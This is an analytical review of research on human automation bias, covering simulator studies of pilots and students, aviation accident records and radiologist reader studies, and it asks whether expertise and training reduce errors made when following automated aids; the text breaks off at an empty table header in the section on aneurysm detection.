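# Do expertise and training reduce automation-bias errors?

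## Automation-bias errors and how their probability is measured

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Such aids include cockpit computers that monitor a flight and programs that diagnose faults in a power plant or mark suspicious areas on a medical scan. They are right most of the time, and people who have one usually do better than people who work alone. But when the aid fails, a person may miss a problem they would have spotted alone, or act on advice they could have refuted by checking the instruments. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, named the phenomenon in the 1990s.

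Organisations that install an automated aid generally rely on its users to catch its mistakes, and hope that skilled or well-trained users will catch more of them. Testing this requires comparing the error rates of experienced professionals and novices, and of people with and without training. Both comparisons are easy to get wrong because "error", "rate" and "experienced" each have several meanings.

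### Two kinds of error and their denominator

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automated aid did not signal it. For example, a driver changes lanes without looking over her shoulder because the blind-spot warning light is off, and hits a car that the sensor missed. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. For example, a driver follows the navigation system's route past a road-closure sign and ends up at a missing bridge. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka adds that people make commission errors either by acting without checking the advice against other information or by acting despite information that contradicts it.

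The error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, which are only the occasions when the aid was silent or wrong. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates flew a simplified simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six, so only 12 events belong in the denominator. The participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

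Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, an omission probability of 41%. Those without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aid's wrong directives misled the aided group an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65% of the time. Dividing the omissions by all 100 events would give a little over 2%, but that figure mostly reflects how rarely the aid failed to announce an event. The 41% measures how often aided participants missed unannounced events. It doesn't show whether the aid was worth having, since the aided group handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

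### Three meanings of "experience"

Studies use the word "experience" for at least three things. Task expertise is skill at doing the job without the aid. Experience with the aid is time spent using it. Training is planned instruction or practice, including failure-exposure training, in which the trainee encounters real misses or wrong advice from the aid. A radiologist with twenty years of practice whose hospital bought an AI program last month has a great deal of task expertise and almost no experience with the aid. A claims clerk who has clicked through the same software for five years may have a great deal of experience with the aid and little task expertise.

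Authors who write about expertise do not always say whether they mean task skill, specific training or experience with the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the experiments up to that date, contrast "naive and expert participants". Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use "system experience" for a person's history with the aid, especially whether that person had seen it fail. Their participants were engineering students who had never seen the task, practiced it for several hours and passed a test on it. These students had some task skill, a good deal of specific training and very little experience with the aid.

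Workers with more years of service usually have more skill, more training and more experience with the aid. Comparing workers by years of service therefore mixes the effects of all three, which need not go in the same direction. Skill should help a person notice wrong advice, but long uneventful use of an aid may lead the same person to stop checking its advice.

### Separating skill from deference

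A small model keeps skill and reliance apart. Let *d* be the deference rate, the share of cases in which the user adopts the advice without an effective check, and let *a* be the user's own accuracy, the chance of getting the case right alone. When the advice is wrong, a user who defers is certain to err. A user who does not defer errs with probability 1 − *a*. So:

P(error | wrong advice) = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) = 1 − *a*(1 − *d*)

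In a hypothetical example, a novice is right 60% of the time when not deferring to the advice (*a* = 0.6), an expert is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), and both defer in 40% of cases. When the advice is wrong, the novice errs 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the time and the expert 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%. A researcher who had only these error rates might conclude that the expert resists automation bias better, although both defer equally often. If the expert instead deferred in 60% of cases, both would err 64% of the time, and the equal error rates would hide the expert's greater reliance on the advice.

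The formula also implies that skill cannot bring the error rate below the rate of deference. A user with perfect skill who defers in 40% of cases still errs 40% of the time. Reducing deference helps skilled users more. If training lowered *d* from 0.4 to 0.2, the expert's error rate would drop by 18 points, to 28%, and the novice's by 12 points, to 52%. The novice gains less because novices often misread the evidence even when they check it.

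Solving for deference gives *d* = 1 − (1 − P)/*a*, where P is the error rate under wrong advice. Measuring *a* requires people who do the same cases without the aid. Skitka could compare aided and unaided people on omission errors because both of her groups faced the same six events. She thought this comparison was impossible for commission errors, since a person with no aid cannot follow bad advice.

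Manzey and colleagues gave the same fault to students with and without an automated aid and counted wrong diagnoses. They used AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system that runs automatically until a fault occurs. The operator then has to find the cause and send the right repair order. Of 56 students, 14 worked alone and 42 had one of three versions of the aid. The simplest version only named the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed it, with no significant difference between the versions. Of the 14 who worked alone, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly.

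The formula gives a deference rate *d* of about 0.38 for these counts, so lack of skill explains very little of the 43% error rate. But the unaided error rate is based on only one error among 14 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. That uncertainty alone would let *d* lie anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.43.

The model's assumptions also may not hold in real work. It assumes that a user who does not defer is as accurate as a user with no aid, but a wrong suggestion may influence even a user who checks carefully. It also requires *a* to be measured on the cases where the aid fails. If those cases are harder than average, using accuracy on ordinary cases would make users look more deferential than they are. And where a task has many possible answers, such as the nine faults in AutoCAMS, a user can reject the aid's advice and still choose a different wrong answer.

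Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate the probability of human error for safety assessments, use the same algebra. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, estimates the chance that an operator who has just failed one task will also fail the next. It takes a weighted average of 1 (certain failure) and the operator's basic error probability. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write this as a single expression whose weight is the "degree of dependence". The expression is the same as the deference formula if the weight is *d* and the basic error probability is 1 − *a*.

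The handbook offers five weights (0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1), but Yang and Park found no documented basis for them, so they estimated the weight from simulator data. This method also needs a baseline. They could not observe how often their student operators erred when unaffected by earlier failures, so they borrowed a basic error rate of 0.001 from another method. For one pair of actions, the calculation gave a dependence weight of 53%. If the students' true basic error rate had been 20%, the same data would have given about 42%.

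### Three routes to a commission error

A deference rate does not show why people deferred. Manzey and colleagues could investigate this because AutoCAMS hides each reading until the operator clicks on it and logs every click. In their first experiment, more than half of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the team stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the click log, they distinguished three ways participants came to accept a false diagnosis.

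Some participants sent the repair order without opening all the readings that the diagnosis called for. Others opened all the necessary readings without taking them in, and could not report them correctly. Some of them recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the false diagnosis, when the flow had been far below normal. Finally, a person can knowingly discount contrary evidence, seeing the contradiction and being able to describe it but following the aid anyway. Only one of the 11 commission errors in the experiment took that form. In the formula, incomplete checking and inattentive looking both count as deference, since neither is an effective check. Discounting fits less neatly, because the check worked and the user overrode it.

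Skill and training could plausibly affect each route, though not equally. Incomplete checking depends partly on effort. In the first experiment, the students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to settle the matter, but completed 91.1% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two faults apart. An expert who immediately knows which readings matter needs less effort to make the same check. Training can teach a checking routine or show the trainee that the aid does fail.

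Inattentive looking is harder to correct, because these people already do what an instruction to check would ask of them. The students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down when the readings conflicted with it, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert pilots gave more attention to cues relevant to a failure, which suggests that abnormal values stand out more to experienced people. But practice also makes a routine faster and more mechanical, so it is uncertain whether skill helps here.

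Whether people discount evidence that contradicts an aid depends on which source they judge more reliable. Task expertise gives them reason to trust their own reading, and training could teach them how often and in what conditions the aid fails. But following the aid against one's own reading is often sensible. If an aid is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases and the user on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the aid is right in about 83% of their disagreements. Discounting is a clear error only where the contrary evidence is decisive, as it was in AutoCAMS, where the readings always contradicted the false diagnosis outright.

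### A model with two feedback loops

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both types of error mainly through attention. They treat automation bias as closely related to complacency, which means monitoring or checking an aid less than a sound strategy requires. In their model, how much a person checks depends on the person, the situation and the aid, and it changes with use. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that drive this change.

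In one feedback loop, the aid gives good advice, so the user trusts it more and checks it less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, so the habit strengthens and the user checks even less. A more reliable aid gives this loop more opportunity to develop, because carelessness leads to errors less often. In the other loop, the user notices that the aid has missed something or given wrong advice, and so trusts it less and checks it more. Manzey and colleagues expected failures to have more effect than successes, and the trust ratings in their second experiment supported this. After one early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

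If the model is right, the effect of years of service depends on whether people have seen the aid fail. Veterans who have never seen it fail would probably check least, and their skill may or may not make up for this. Veterans who have caught it in a mistake would probably check more. Novices have had no time to grow careless, but those who cannot judge the raw evidence have little reason to consult it, so they may defer to the aid from the start. Trainees who practise only with a faultless aid would probably begin to check less before they start the job. Trainees who see failures in practice would probably still be checking when they start work, but could lose the habit over a long period without failures.

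The evidence for the success loop is weaker than that for the failure loop. In the first experiment the students opened fewer readings as time went on, but the ones they dropped were useful extras, and they kept opening about 93% of the strictly necessary ones. The second experiment varied the length of the quiet period. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The success loop should have produced more errors after the longer period, but the groups were too small to support a conclusion from the difference. The team concedes that a few hours in a laboratory may also be too short to show carelessness that grows over months or years.

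Parasuraman and Manzey's review also claims, more bluntly, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the loops if it means that training cannot eliminate the bias. But it would be too strong to say that training does nothing, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors.

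### Comparing two groups

Researchers compare error probabilities in three ways, and the same result can look large or modest depending on which they use. The risk difference subtracts one probability from the other. The risk ratio divides one by the other. The odds ratio divides the odds of an error in one case by the odds in the other, where the odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. The table applies all three to the invented expert and novice, and to the 88 students in the second AutoCAMS experiment. Half of those students had received one false diagnosis at the start of the session. When another came at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not received the earlier one.

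| Measure | Calculation | Invented expert (46%) v. novice (64%) | Manzey and colleagues: earlier failure (2 of 44) v. none (9 of 44), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | −18 points | −16 points (−29 to −2) |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₂ | 0.72 | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.97) |
| Odds ratio | p₁/(1 − p₁) ÷ p₂/(1 − p₂) | 0.48 | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.91) |

The odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree when errors are rare but diverge when errors are common, as they often are in automation-bias studies when the advice is wrong. The invented expert errs 72% as often as the novice, but the odds ratio of 0.48 could be misread as "half as likely to err". A risk ratio can also mislead if the underlying rates are missing, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

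The intervals in the last column are wide because each student had only one critical opportunity, so 88 students over several days of sessions produced only 11 errors. Given these figures, the earlier failure might have prevented nearly all commission errors or hardly any. If one more student in the group that experienced the earlier failure had followed the false diagnosis, the interval for the risk ratio would have extended to 1.15 and so included the possibility of no effect.

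Several answers from one person give less information about the probability of error than the same number of answers from different people, because errors cluster in particular people. In Skitka's flight experiment, 23% of the aided participants made the commission error on all six occasions. If every participant had had an independent 65% chance of error each time, about 8% would have done so. The usual correction divides the total number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of opportunities per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. With 40 people, six opportunities each and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 observations are equivalent to about 69 independent ones.

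Testing people repeatedly also changes the behavior being measured. If the failure loop works as Manzey and colleagues describe, people who notice the aid's first error check more carefully from then on. Researchers who want to know how often people err the first time the aid fails therefore have to recruit more people instead of giving each person more opportunities. An experiment with one opportunity per person needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in commission errors from 20% to 10%.

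## Simulator studies and accident records of pilots and controllers

Research on automation bias began in aviation, and pilots and air traffic controllers are among the most thoroughly trained people who use automated aids. Researchers can also safely make an aid fail at a chosen moment in a simulator, so aviation should be one of the easier fields in which to test whether experience protects people. A good test would give experienced and inexperienced people the same task and the same failures, and would measure how well each group does without the aid. Most aviation experiments lack at least one of these parts. Researchers put professionals in a simulator, make the aid fail and count the errors, which doesn't show whether novices would have done worse.

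### Airline pilots in the simulator

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly aircraft with computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Later authors usually quote the findings that the pilots missed about 55% of the events the automation failed to signal and that all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

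If those figures are right, professional training does not make people immune to automation bias. But the engine result is harder to interpret, because shutting down an engine on a doubtful warning may be reasonable even when other instruments look normal. A pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft, while a twin-engined airliner can fly on its remaining engine. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their gauges were always accurate, so following the aid against the gauges was clearly a mistake, but pilots in real aircraft have no such guarantee. And because every pilot shut down the engine, the result cannot show any difference between more and less experienced pilots.

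Mosier and her colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their decisions, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported that they already felt accountable for how they flew and used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The team found this pattern only after the experiment, by sorting pilots according to their own reports, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It does suggest that pilots with similar careers can differ considerably in how they use the same equipment. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. Some AutoCAMS students misremembered the nitrogen flow in much the same way.

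Some authors also cite the experiment for the claim that its more experienced pilots made more omission errors. That would fit the idea that long, uneventful use of automation makes people careless, but a correlation within one small group of professionals is weak evidence for it. If 25 pilots showed a correlation of 0.4 between flight hours and missed events, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.7. Pilots with more hours are also older and may have spent more of their careers on older aircraft, so something other than experience could explain the errors. Such a sample also contains no novices, so even if the veterans missed more events than their junior colleagues, both groups could have missed far fewer than beginners would.

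Airline pilots also work in pairs, so one pilot's error probability is not the crew's. If each of two people missed 31% of unannounced events, and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by having 144 students fly a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs, with 48 crews of each kind. In the pairs, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. A likely reason is that both people relied on the same aid, so both took the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

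NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel experiment with two-person crews of real pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem there too. The experiment is further evidence that trained crews make these errors, but it cannot show how much training helped because it included no novices. It also had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Why the pilots' and students' rates cannot be subtracted

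The pilots' 55% is hard to compare with the 41% of unannounced events that aided undergraduates missed in Skitka's first experiment, because the tasks were so different. The 14-percentage-point gap therefore doesn't clearly show that professionals did worse than students.

The students responded to simple events by pressing a button. If nobody responded to a gauge in the red zone, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. Mosier's pilots flew scenarios modelled on work in an airliner, where an unsignalled event can be much harder to notice and the pilot has many other things to do.

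By the deference formula, the students' 41% miss rate, compared with 3% for unaided students, implies that they relied on the aid's silence about 39% of the time. The pilots' deference rate depends on how many events they would have missed without automation, which the quoted 55% does not include. If they would have missed 30% because the events were hard to spot, their 55% implies a deference rate of about 36%, slightly lower than the students'. If they would have missed only 3%, it implies about 54%. So the pilots could have been either less or more deferential than the students.

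The two groups also had different experience with their aids. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail and underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was 94% for both announcements and directives. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35). Airline pilots spend years with equipment that fails far less often, so they may have good reason to trust it more than a student trusts an unfamiliar program.

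Error rates can change even when the task and the kind of participant stay the same. The 144 students in Skitka's crew experiment used the same simulation as the 80 in the first one, but flew four simulated flights instead of eight:

| Skitka's student experiments | First experiment, with the aid | Crew experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of six | 2.44 (41%) | 1.85 (31%) |
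| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | 3.25 (54%) |

Extra instructions explain most of the fall in commission errors. Two-thirds of the students in the crew experiment were either told to verify every directive or taught about automation bias. Those with the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong directives (64%), almost the same as in the first experiment. The 10-point fall in omission errors is harder to explain, because none of the instructions, the second crew member or an on-screen prompt to verify had a significant effect on those errors. The shorter session may have left less time for attention to fade, or the difference may be partly chance. If the crew experiment had used pilots, it would have been easy to attribute those 10 points to their flying skill.

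*Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press article in Aviation Today about the first experiment, made this kind of leap from students to professionals early on. It treated the gap between the aided and unaided students as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The gap is certainly a warning about what an aid can do to attention. But results from 80 volunteers with a few minutes of practice cannot show how often airline crews would miss the same events, and they give no reason to assume that crews would miss more or fewer than the students did.

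### Professionals and novices on the same task

In a 1998 experiment included in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Singh and colleagues gave the same task to non-pilots and to pilots who had flown about 440 hours on average. The pilots detected more of the automation's failures but still showed complacency.

Singh's pilots became complacent, but they caught more failures than the non-pilots. The experiment therefore supports the claim that experienced people also make these errors, but is evidence against the claim that they make them as often as novices. Authors often treat these claims as the same. A reviewer who cites the experiment only to show that "experts are not immune" is correct, but omits its evidence on how much expertise helps.

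How much expertise helps is still uncertain. Pilots practise scanning instruments, so they may have caught more failures because they were better at the underlying task, even if they relied on the automation just as much. Safety depends on the total number of failures caught, so the pilots would be the better choice. But a training designer needs to know how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from better checking.

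The pilots' experience was also modest. A US airline transport pilot certificate normally requires 1,500 hours, so 440 hours is closer to an advanced trainee's experience than to an airline captain's. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the advantage keeps growing over a career, levels off once a pilot has mastered the basic scan, or shrinks as the pilot gets used to reliable equipment.

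Two other aviation experiments instead measured how an aid affects trained people's performance when it fails. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments, and found that they were worse at detecting engine malfunctions with an automated engine-alerting display than when they monitored the engines themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft on converging paths. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid than with it.

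Unlike a bare error rate, these designs include an unaided baseline, so they are good evidence that automation can lower the performance of qualified people when the automation fails. But neither design compares experts with novices. A controller who misses a conflict because the aid was silent might still miss far fewer conflicts than a trainee would, and might be better able to recover afterwards. The controllers' result also rests on a single critical conflict, and another might have been easier or harder to see.

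A study that combined these designs would need about 200 professionals and 200 novices, with one failure per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 41% and 55%. Airline pilots and controllers are harder to recruit in such numbers than undergraduates. With 37 people in each group, a study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 30 points or more, so a small study that finds no significant difference between professionals and novices is poor evidence that the two groups err equally often.

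### Student pilots and operational aircrew in France

In a more recent experiment, described in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) compared 37 French military student pilots with 37 pilots and navigators from operational fighter squadrons. The students were 20 to 28 years old and knew about air missions only in theory. The operational aircrew were 29 to 46 and had experience of close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops.

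On each of 64 trials, the participant received a description of an enemy target and two conflicting satellite images, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to choose an image. The researchers had picked pairs in which each image was about equally likely to be chosen, so mainly the labels and the kind of adviser could sway the decision.

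The table gives the share of choices that went to the human controller. The intervals are calculated from the means and test statistics that Marchand and colleagues published.

| Adviser with the higher reliability label | Student pilots | Operational aircrew | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% | 89% | +13 points (1 to 25) |
| Neither (equal labels) | 60% | 71% | +11 points (−2 to 24) |
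| AI drone | 37% | 28% | −9 points (−25 to 7) |

Both groups usually chose the adviser with the higher label. When the labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human, while the students' preference fell just short of statistical significance. According to the abstract, the preference was stronger among the experts, but a direct comparison of the groups gave a p-value of 0.08, so the difference may be due to chance.

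The clearer finding is that experienced aircrew followed the labels more consistently than students. When the human had the higher label, students picked the AI's image 24% of the time and operational aircrew 11%. When the AI had the higher label, students picked the human's image 37% of the time and operational aircrew 28%. The difference between the groups was significant when the two conditions were analysed together. The team suggests that squadron training and real missions may standardise how people respond to their aids, which would also explain why the aircrew's choices varied less from person to person.

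None of these figures is an automation-bias error rate. No image was right or wrong, so nobody could make a commission error. Participants also had no instruments to check the images against and could not find the target themselves, so they could only choose which of two advisers to believe. A pilot who prefers a human controller to a drone here might still miss an engine fault when the cockpit alert fails to sound. Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent from their experiment and suggest that it may be getting weaker in modern settings. The first claim is fair if it means only that neither group favoured the AI. The experiment cannot support the second, because participants had no chance to make the errors that earlier researchers had counted.

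Age is another difficulty because every member of the operational group was older than every student, so the effects of age and flying experience cannot be separated. The operational aircrew may also have had experience with human ground controllers, whereas the AI drone was part of an imagined future combat system. They may therefore have preferred the human because they knew that kind of adviser better, not because of general skill. The team adds that aircrew who know the mission may have been more aware of the risk of hitting the wrong target, which could also have led them to prefer the human.

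Marchand and colleagues had noticed that earlier studies with similar designs disagreed. In one, 40 people from an air base, aged 36 on average, chose the automated adviser more often as the risk increased. In another, 126 students, aged 19 on average, showed no significant preference. The team took this to suggest that older, more experienced people were more prone to automation bias, and predicted that the operational aircrew in their own experiment would favour the AI. When both groups did the same task, the aircrew leaned away from it. The earlier results may have differed because of the studies' tasks, advisers or participants, so the contrast between them was a poor guide to the effect of experience.

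### Accident records

People may behave differently in simulators, where nothing is at stake, so accidents and serious incidents, which have real consequences, are another place to look for the effect of experience. Investigators have described many cases in which crews relied too heavily on automation, and the crews were often highly experienced. These cases show that experience doesn't rule out the error, but they can't show whether it makes the error more or less likely.

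Accident records lack the denominator needed to calculate error rates. They contain some of the errors, generally those with serious consequences, but omit flights on which the aid failed, the crew noticed, and everyone landed safely. If experienced crews caught 95% of such failures and inexperienced crews 50%, the records would include only cases from the missed 5% and 50%, without showing how many failures either group had faced. Marchand and colleagues cite an estimate that human error contributes to 70–80% of air accidents, which has the same limitation. It is a share of accidents and doesn't measure the chance that a pilot will err on a given flight.

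The second problem is that airlines have few inexperienced crews to compare with. In a survey of 273 airline pilots with experience of advanced automated aircraft (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010), 54.5% had flown their current type of aircraft for over four years and another 22.3% for two to four years. If these pilots are typical, about 77% of the pilots in accidents would have more than two years on their aircraft even if experience made no difference.

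The effect of experience could be estimated as a risk ratio, which is the ratio of experienced to inexperienced pilots in the accident file divided by the same ratio among all pilots who faced a failure of the aid. Suppose that a file held 75 events, each classified by the experience of one pilot, and that pilots with more than two years on type faced 77% of all failures. If both groups were equally likely to err, the file would contain about 58 experienced pilots. It would contain about 47 if experienced pilots were half as likely to err, and about 65 if they were twice as likely. An actual count of 58 would give a risk ratio close to 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.8. Even with accurate data on which pilots faced failures, 75 events would be too few to distinguish a substantial benefit of experience from a substantial harm.

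The denominator is a guess because the survey covers pilots who chose to respond, while the calculation requires the experience of the pilots who were flying when an aid failed. If the true share were 87% instead of 77%, the same 58 events would suggest that experience roughly halves the risk, and if it were 67%, they would suggest that experience raises the risk by about 70%. Airlines also do not assign flights at random, so senior pilots may fly larger aircraft, longer routes or different schedules, which could change how often an aid fails and how hard the failure is to notice.

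"Two years on type" is also a poor measure of expertise, because a captain with 15,000 hours who has just moved to a new aircraft would count as inexperienced. Investigators assign the label "dependence on automation" after they know how the flight ended. If a junior pilot and a veteran both missed the same unsignalled fault, an investigator might attribute the first case to inexperience and the second to over-reliance. Veterans would then be overrepresented among automation cases because of how investigators classify them, whatever the real error rates were.

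Accident reports are much more useful as a source of scenarios. An investigator can describe what the automation did, which instruments contradicted it and what the crew was busy with. Researchers can then recreate the situation in a simulator and test crews with different levels of experience. Every crew faces the failure, so researchers know how many crews encountered it, a number missing from accident reports. Airlines' routine flight-data recordings could supply part of that number for real operations by showing how often an aid failed on flights that ended normally. But a recording of switches and flight paths would not always show whether the crew had checked the aid or been lucky.

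## Reader studies of clinicians given wrong advice

In a reader study, medical imaging researchers give the same scans to a group of doctors and decide beforehand which scans will carry wrong advice. Because they know the correct answer for each scan, they can count the opportunities for error that accident files leave out. Teaching hospitals employ both trainees and experienced doctors, so a team can test both on the same cases. The main weakness of these studies is their small samples, because specialists have little time for experiments. Several include only two to five people at a given level of experience.

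### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast findings. The researchers presented a suggested category for each mammogram as an AI system's output, but they had simulated the system and planted its errors. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The five radiologists in the most senior group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

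The last two columns of the table are estimates from the deference formula.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error probability under wrong advice | Estimated deference rate (*d*) | Estimated own accuracy (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
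| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists erred about two-thirds as often as the inexperienced ones (a risk ratio of 0.68). The gap was 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 38 points calculated from the published means and standard deviations. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even though one group had only five radiologists. The inexperienced group's odds of error were 3.4 times as high, which looks like a larger difference only because errors were so common.

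The moderately experienced group did only 5 points better than the inexperienced group, with an interval from about −6 to +16 points, so the study gives little evidence that the first years of practice help. Nearly all of the improvement with experience appeared in the five veterans. Their many more years of reading may explain this, or they may have differed from their colleagues in some other way, such as how much of their work was breast imaging.

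Less experienced radiologists were also more biased when the supposed AI suggested a higher category than the correct one. The inexperienced group scored 4.0 on the team's measure of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. Errors in this direction make a finding look more suspicious than it is, so they tend to lead to unnecessary follow-up. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups.

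### How much of the gap is deference

Dratsch and his colleagues did not have the radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions, so they had no direct measure of anyone's own accuracy. The two accuracy figures for each group can stand in for it if some assumptions hold. The deference formula already covers wrong suggestions. When the suggestion is right, a radiologist who defers is correct, and one who does not defer is correct with probability *a*, which gives a matching pair:

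P(correct | right advice) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*

P(correct | wrong advice) = (1 − *d*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *d*. For the inexperienced group, *d* is 0.797 − 0.198, or about 0.60, and *a* is 0.198 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.49. For the very experienced group, *d* is about 0.37 and *a* is about 0.72.

By these estimates, the veterans were better at grading mammograms and less likely to defer to the suggestion, and the two advantages mattered about equally. The novices' error rate would have fallen from 80% to about 71% with the veterans' skill alone, or to about 69% with the veterans' deference rate alone. With both, it would have fallen to 54.5%.

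The calculation assumes that people defer equally often to right and wrong suggestions. But a wrong suggestion clashes with what an experienced radiologist sees, so experienced radiologists probably defer to wrong suggestions less often than to right ones. The calculation also assumes that the 12 cases with wrong suggestions were as easy as the other 28. If those 12 were harder, the true deference rates were lower in every group.

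A cruder check uses only the results under wrong advice. If both groups had deferred equally often on those 12 cases, the veterans' own accuracy would have had to be 2.3 times the novices' (45.5 ÷ 19.8). For example, if the veterans could grade 80% of the cases correctly alone, the novices could have graded only 35% correctly. Novices might do that badly on a scale with several neighbouring categories, so a difference in skill alone could explain the gap, but it would have to be very large.

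### When following the aid is sensible

The same algebra shows who gains from an aid overall. When the advice is right, deference adds *d*(1 − *a*) to a person's accuracy by correcting cases they would have got wrong. When the advice is wrong, it subtracts *da* by introducing errors in cases they would have got right. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the net effect on accuracy is *d*(*r* − *a*). Deferring therefore helps people who are less accurate than the aid and harms those who are more accurate.

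The suggestions were right in 70% of the 40 test cases. With them, the inexperienced radiologists were about 62% accurate overall, compared with an estimated 49% on their own. The veterans were about 71% accurate, compared with an estimated 72% on their own. The inexperienced radiologists made many more errors than the veterans when the advice was wrong, but the supposed AI probably improved their overall accuracy and did nothing for the veterans'. Training the inexperienced radiologists to ignore the suggestions would have reduced their automation-bias errors but made their overall performance worse, unless it also taught them to recognise which suggestions were wrong.

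The percentages would not carry over to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice, without using a real product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, as at the start of the success loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. After that, three in ten suggestions were wrong, often enough for an alert reader to grow suspicious, so the averages combine responses to the first error with responses to later ones.

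### Studies with an unaided reading

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), at the Technical University of Munich, filled the largest gap in this design by having every reader work both with and without the aid. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with the marks of a commercial AI program. In ten scans the program had marked something that was not an aneurysm, usually a loop in a blood vessel.

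The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table gives the share of each group's 30 ratings of the falsely marked places that were 1. If a rating of 1 counts as correct, the deference rate can be calculated directly from the two readings, without estimating any radiologist's own accuracy.

| Radiologists (three per group) | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with the false mark | Estimated deference rate |
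|---|---|---|---|
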